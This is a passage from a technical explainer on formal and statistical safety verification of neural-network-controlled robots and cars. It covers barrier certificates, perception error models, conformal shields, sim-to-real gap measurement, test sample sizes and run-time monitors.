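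Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its number formats. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs taken from neural networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong, so these tools are not ready to verify neural network code.

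### Making the deployed network predictable

Engineers can instead change how the network runs. If the robot always adds in the same order at the same precision, interval arithmetic that follows this order is practically sound. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need such strong assumptions. The verifier must account for every relevant detail of the software, and an update that changes the order of addition would make the proof outdated. *TAO* also warns that removing the variation slows computation and takes engineering effort.

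Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores each number as a whole number of small steps, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard suggested fixed-point networks in 2020, and Szász and colleagues also consider them a way to achieve practical soundness.

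Fixed-point arithmetic may be the simplest choice for a network as small as the cup robot's speed network. But rounding the trained weights to thousandths produces a slightly different network, so the engineer has to verify the rounded version with the same arithmetic the robot will use.

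## Guarantees for the whole system and their transfer to hardware

A proof about the cup robot's speed network shows only that the network outputs an acceptable speed. Whether the gripper hits the panel also depends on how quickly the arm stops, how large the sensor's error can be and how often the software reads it. To prove a property of the robot itself, an engineer has to combine the network with models of the sensors and the machine, and verify the whole closed loop.

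### A car that has to stop in time

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a stopped lorry. Let d be the distance to the lorry in metres and v the car's speed in metres per second. The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second, the software reads the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the car never speeds up on the approach. The property to prove is that d never falls below 0.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car could be in at each step. Suppose the car starts to brake 24 to 26 m from the lorry, at 14 to 15 m/s, and the brakes slow it by 5 to 6 m/s every second. One step later it is between 22.5 and 24.6 m away and moving at 13.4 to 14.5 m/s. After 30 such steps, even the fastest car with the weakest brakes has stopped, at least 1.5 m short of the lorry. The calculation covers every combination of distance, speed and braking in the stated ranges.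 If a neural network controls the brakes, the analysis must also bound the network's output for each set of states. These bounds are usually a little too wide, and the excess can build up until the sets include collisions that cannot happen.

A barrier certificate proves the property without following the car through time. It is a safety certificate of the kind used in the cersyve benchmark, a function V that is at most 0 only in safe states and stays at most 0 from then on. For the braking car,

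V(d, v) = v²/10 − d

works, because v²/10 is the distance the car needs to stop. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², v²/10 and d fall by the same amount, so V stays constant, and harder braking lowers it. While the car isn't braking, it covers up to v/10 metres before the next reading, so it must brake unless d − v/10 ≥ v²/10. At 15 m/s, it must brake once d is below 24 m. If the distance estimate can be 2 m too high, the threshold rises to 26 m.

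This proof holds for unlimited time and for every starting state with V ≤ 0, but it requires finding V, which is much harder for a walking robot than for a car on a straight road. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) call a set like the one defined by V ≤ 0 a control invariant set.

Both methods need limits on how the machine moves and on how wrong its perception can be. On a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 28 m to stop. With the 26 m threshold, the brakes might not come on until the car is 22.5 m from the lorry, and it would then hit the lorry at 6.7 m/s. On a dry road, overestimating the distance by 4 m could lead to a collision at 4.5 m/s.

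### Error models for learned perception

Miao and colleagues study cruise control that uses a camera and neural networks to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Engineers know how to verify the controller, but nobody has a specification for the networks' errors. A perception contract provides one by defining which estimates the perception software may return for each true state. The contract for the braking car could allow any estimate within 2 m of the true distance. The barrier certificate proves that the car is safe with any of these estimates. Researchers use recorded data to check whether the software's estimates stay within 2 m.

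Learned perception may have no useful fixed error limit, so Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate how often errors of each size occur. They divide the possible states into small tiles, collect many estimates in each tile and count the errors. A Clopper–Pearson interval turns each count into a range for that error's probability. The model checker PRISM then finds the lowest probability that the closed loop satisfies the specification, given any error probabilities within those ranges. The guarantee is

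Pr_data[ Pr_run[specification holds] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α,

which has the nested form that Li and colleagues recommend for uncertain quantities. It assumes that the data come from independent runs in the same environment as the runs it covers.

In one test, a simulated agent walked to a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. For α = 0.05, they verified success probabilities of at least 69% to 84%, depending on where the agent started. The agent never failed in four sets of 1,000 test runs under unchanged conditions. The bounds are this loose partly because each tile treats slightly different states as one. In a separate comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.75 units raised the verified probability from 4% to 70% for the same agent.

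The 95% confidence is also doubtful. The published algorithm divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the possible estimates within each tile, but not among the 576 tiles. Each tile's ranges are then right with 95% confidence, but the chance that the ranges are right for every tile may be much lower.

Peper and colleagues also verified a car that uses images to estimate its position on a hill. They report a success probability of 99.91%, but for a car already moving at nearly full speed and only a few time steps from the goal.

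### Checking the guarantee in new conditions

The error model applies only where the team collected its data. Peper and colleagues therefore add a check for a new environment. They start by assuming that all error probabilities are equally likely, then use new estimates gathered there to calculate how plausible the various probabilities are for each tile. The confidence for that tile is the probability that the new error probabilities lie within the old ranges. If the confidence for the whole model is 1 − γ, the old guarantee holds in the new environment with that confidence. The new data must also come from independent runs.

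In the waypoint test, the confidence was 65% to 78% when nothing had changed, and zero in all ten environments where Peper and colleagues had shifted the agent's estimates. The agent's success rate in those environments was between 2.5% and 50.5%, so the check correctly rejected the old guarantee. These shifts were large, and the researchers left out smaller ones because they couldn't establish whether the old model still applied. A robot's owner would find the check most useful for those smaller shifts, since they would notice a success rate of 3% without statistics.

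The figures of 65% to 78% are median confidence levels over the tiles, while the theorem's confidence level is the lowest of any tile. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a tile with little data can have very low confidence. The median is a good warning signal, but half the tiles could have lower confidence, including those next to an obstacle.

### Sets of possible states

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and it needs no model of how the errors arise. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for an aircraft on a taxiway. A network uses a camera image to estimate which of 15 possible states the robot is in, each a combination of one of five sideways positions and one of three headings.

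The team set aside 15% of its 5,500 images, or 825, for calibration. In a common version of the method, each calibration image gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state, so a high score means a bad mistake. If a new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 826. It is therefore among the lowest 785 with a probability of just over 95%. The software takes the 785th lowest calibration score as its limit and includes every state whose score for the new image does not exceed it. The resulting guarantee is

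Pr[true state is in the set] ≥ 1 − α,

here with α = 0.05. The probability covers both the calibration images and the new one, so there is no separate confidence level. The data must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely.

The robot then uses a shield, which is software that blocks unsafe actions. Scarbro and colleagues' shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If no action passes, the robot is stuck and needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling a person. Conformal prediction generally made failures less likely, but the robot was very likely to get stuck when the sets were meant to contain the true state at least 99% of the time.

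The 95% applies to a single image. Over 30 images with independent errors, all 30 sets would contain the true state only 21% of the time. Scarbro and colleagues' theorem covers whole runs, but it assumes perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. Under those assumptions, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk that the shield allows for each action. With their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this limit is 96% after 30 steps, so the theorem guarantees only a 4% chance of avoiding unsafe states.

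Exchangeability is also a problem because the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running, then repeating the process. They leave a safety guarantee for the shielded robot with imperfect perception to future work.

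### Widening the model by the measured gap

To carry over to hardware, a proof needs a limit on how far the real robot can differ from its model, which correlations between simulated and real success rates don't provide. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure such a limit on hardware. Their simple model treats the robot as a point that drives forward and turns. They send the real robot to a random position, give it a random command and compare where it ends up with the model's prediction. After N such measurements, they take the largest difference, Λ, as the gap.

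If more than a fraction ε of all differences exceeded Λ, the chance of seeing none of them in N independent measurements would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Therefore, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new difference is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds only if the new difference comes from the same distribution of positions and commands as the measurements.

Next, they add a random disturbance of up to Λ to the model at every step and test the controller on this model in simulation. For both robots, 300 simulated runs supported a success probability of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

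| | Robotarium | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | small wheeled robots in a remote-access laboratory | four-legged walking robot |
| Measurements of the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of one-step differences within the gap, at 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Successful runs on hardware | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

The robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the team didn't adjust the controllers on the hardware. On their own, 40 successes in 40 runs support a failure rate below about 7% at 95% confidence, and 10 successes in 10 runs support a rate below about 26%. The results are encouraging but can't confirm the 99% from simulation.

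The proof doesn't establish 99% for the hardware either, because the measured gap applies to one time step and a run can last 200 steps. If each step independently had a 99.5% probability of staying within the gap, all 200 would do so in only 37% of runs. At the quadruped's 97%, all 200 would do so in only 0.2% of runs. The robots probably do far better than this, because exceeding the gap for one step rarely causes a crash, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

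The widened model also draws each disturbance at random, so over many steps the disturbances largely cancel. A real robot with a worn wheel may instead pull to the left at every step. Each step could lie within the widened model, yet 300 random simulations would almost certainly never produce the whole path. A reachability analysis would cover it, because it accounts for the worst disturbance at every step.

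The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the environment. An earlier paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), estimated the gap in a walking quadruped's safety margin, such as its distance to an obstacle, separately for several environments. For example, if the worst average margin in simulation is 30 cm and the average difference from reality is never more than 10 cm, the worst average margin on the robot is at least 20 cm. The paper reports that repeated runs of the procedure gave consistent results and could distinguish between the environments.

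### When "reality" is another simulator

A single number for the gap has to be large enough for the worst case, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) replaced the number with a function γ(x, u) that gives a separate limit for each state x and command u. They compared the model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and fitted a function at least as large as every difference. To cover the states between grid points, they added Lδ, where δ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the quantities involved can change.

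They describe the result as having "100% correctness guarantees". But L comes from a finite set of samples, so it may be too low. The guarantee also assumes that the simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and command.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, the same three researchers (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) later showed that a guarantee advertised as 100% can fail when this assumption is false. They ran a controller designed by the 2024 method 1,000 times from one starting position in the Gazebo simulator. The simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs because the simulator wasn't repeatable.

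Their new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and command, and limits the gap between the model and the average result. A controller designed this way had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The stated guarantee of 95.95% covers only the average path. If a robot hit the left wall of a corridor in half its runs and the right wall in the other half, its average path would run safely down the middle. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence for individual paths, since they support a collision rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only from the one starting position tested. The 95.95% is also uncertain, because the paper's formula gives only about 57% with the settings it lists. One of the figures is probably a misprint.

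*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for the function γ, so nobody has to choose its form in advance.

| Work | What stands for reality | Form of the gap | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues, 2022 | two kinds of physical robot | one number | 99.5% or 97% of one-step differences, at 95% confidence |
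| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024 | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators | function with a chosen form | every state, if the Lipschitz constants are right |
| Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025 | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators | neural network | every state, if the Lipschitz constants are right |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026 | PyBullet and Gazebo simulators | function for the average next state | 95.95% or 93.8%, for the average path |

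Only Akella and colleagues measured the gap on physical machines. The other three papers measure the gap between simple equations and a detailed simulator, and assume the simulator closely matches the real world. Their methods could in principle use hardware data, but that data would be hard to collect over a grid. Collecting the data for the wheeled robot in the 2026 paper took 8.7 hours in simulation, and somebody would have to reposition a real robot before every measurement.

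### What 299 successes show

The sample sizes in Akella and colleagues' work come from a short calculation that also applies to tests of a finished policy. If a policy fails in a share p of trials, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this first drops below 5% at n = 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

A laboratory that sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, the laboratory needs 473 in total to make the 1% claim.

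To have a good chance of passing such a test, a policy must have a true failure rate well below the limit. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim, but it gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

Dependent trials weaken the claim. Suppose the laboratory runs its trials in 30 sessions of about ten, and the lighting and the state of the motors determine whether a whole session succeeds or fails. The laboratory then has only 30 independent results, which support the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

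Distribution shift can weaken the guarantee more. If all 299 trials took place in daylight and the robot will do a fifth of its work at night, the trials don't bound its failure rate at night. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%.

Retraining restarts the count because it produces a different policy. The developer may have good reason to expect similar behaviour, but the calculation doesn't take this into account. Developers can also misuse restarts. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tests up to 20 such policies and stops when one passes, there is a 64% chance that one will pass. A report on the successful test should therefore include the number of policies that failed it.

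For rare events, the amount of testing required quickly becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Strictly, any change to the driving software during that time would restart the count.

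### Monitors that watch the running system

A run-time monitor raises an alarm when the running system violates its specification. It only has to check the current situation, not predict every situation in advance. For the braking car, a monitor could compute v²/10 − d at every reading and apply the brakes before the value reaches 0.

That monitor needs the value of d. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that many specifications concern things that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a gripper is holding an object. A separate detector for each of these would add its own errors. Their monitor instead uses a pretrained network to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies reference images, for example of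 an empty gripper, and the monitor treats the gripper as empty as long as the current embedding is close enough to that of one of the reference images. In one example, the distance limit was 0.409 and the distances at four successive steps were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raised the alarm at the fourth step, when the gripper had grasped the object.

Conformal prediction sets the limit, so the monitor also depends on exchangeable data. A new camera or a different kind of cup could change the distances without changing what the gripper does.

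Miao and colleagues' system corrects the perception instead of raising an alarm. A network trained on past errors infers a set of possible true states from each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the camera software estimates a distance of 30 m in fog but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 m, the car behaves as if it were 22 m. They tested this in simulation on 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%), and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues think the other 12 may have failed because the inferred set didn't contain the true state. Like the offline proofs, the correction thus depends on an error model learned from data.

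Monitors also have to act in time. At 15 m/s, a car travels another 7.5 m if the alarm comes half a second late, so the engineer still needs the braking model to decide when the alarm must sound. A safe action must also still be available. A car can usually stop, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

A monitor can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support a strong safety claim. Suppose the policy completes 299 trials without causing a dangerous situation, and the monitor then handles 299 dangerous situations in a row. Each result gives a limit with 95% confidence: the policy causes dangerous situations in fewer than 1% of runs, and the monitor fails in fewer than 1% of those situations. Multiplying the two limits gives an accident rate below 0.01%, with at least 90% confidence. Direct trials would require about 23,000 runs without an accident to show the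 same thing at that confidence. However, the calculation holds only if the situations used to test the monitor are typical of those the policy actually causes. If these occur in fewer than 1% of runs, collecting 299 of them would take about 30,000 runs or more, so in practice the laboratory has to stage them. Staged situations, like injected faults, leave out the unforeseen ones.
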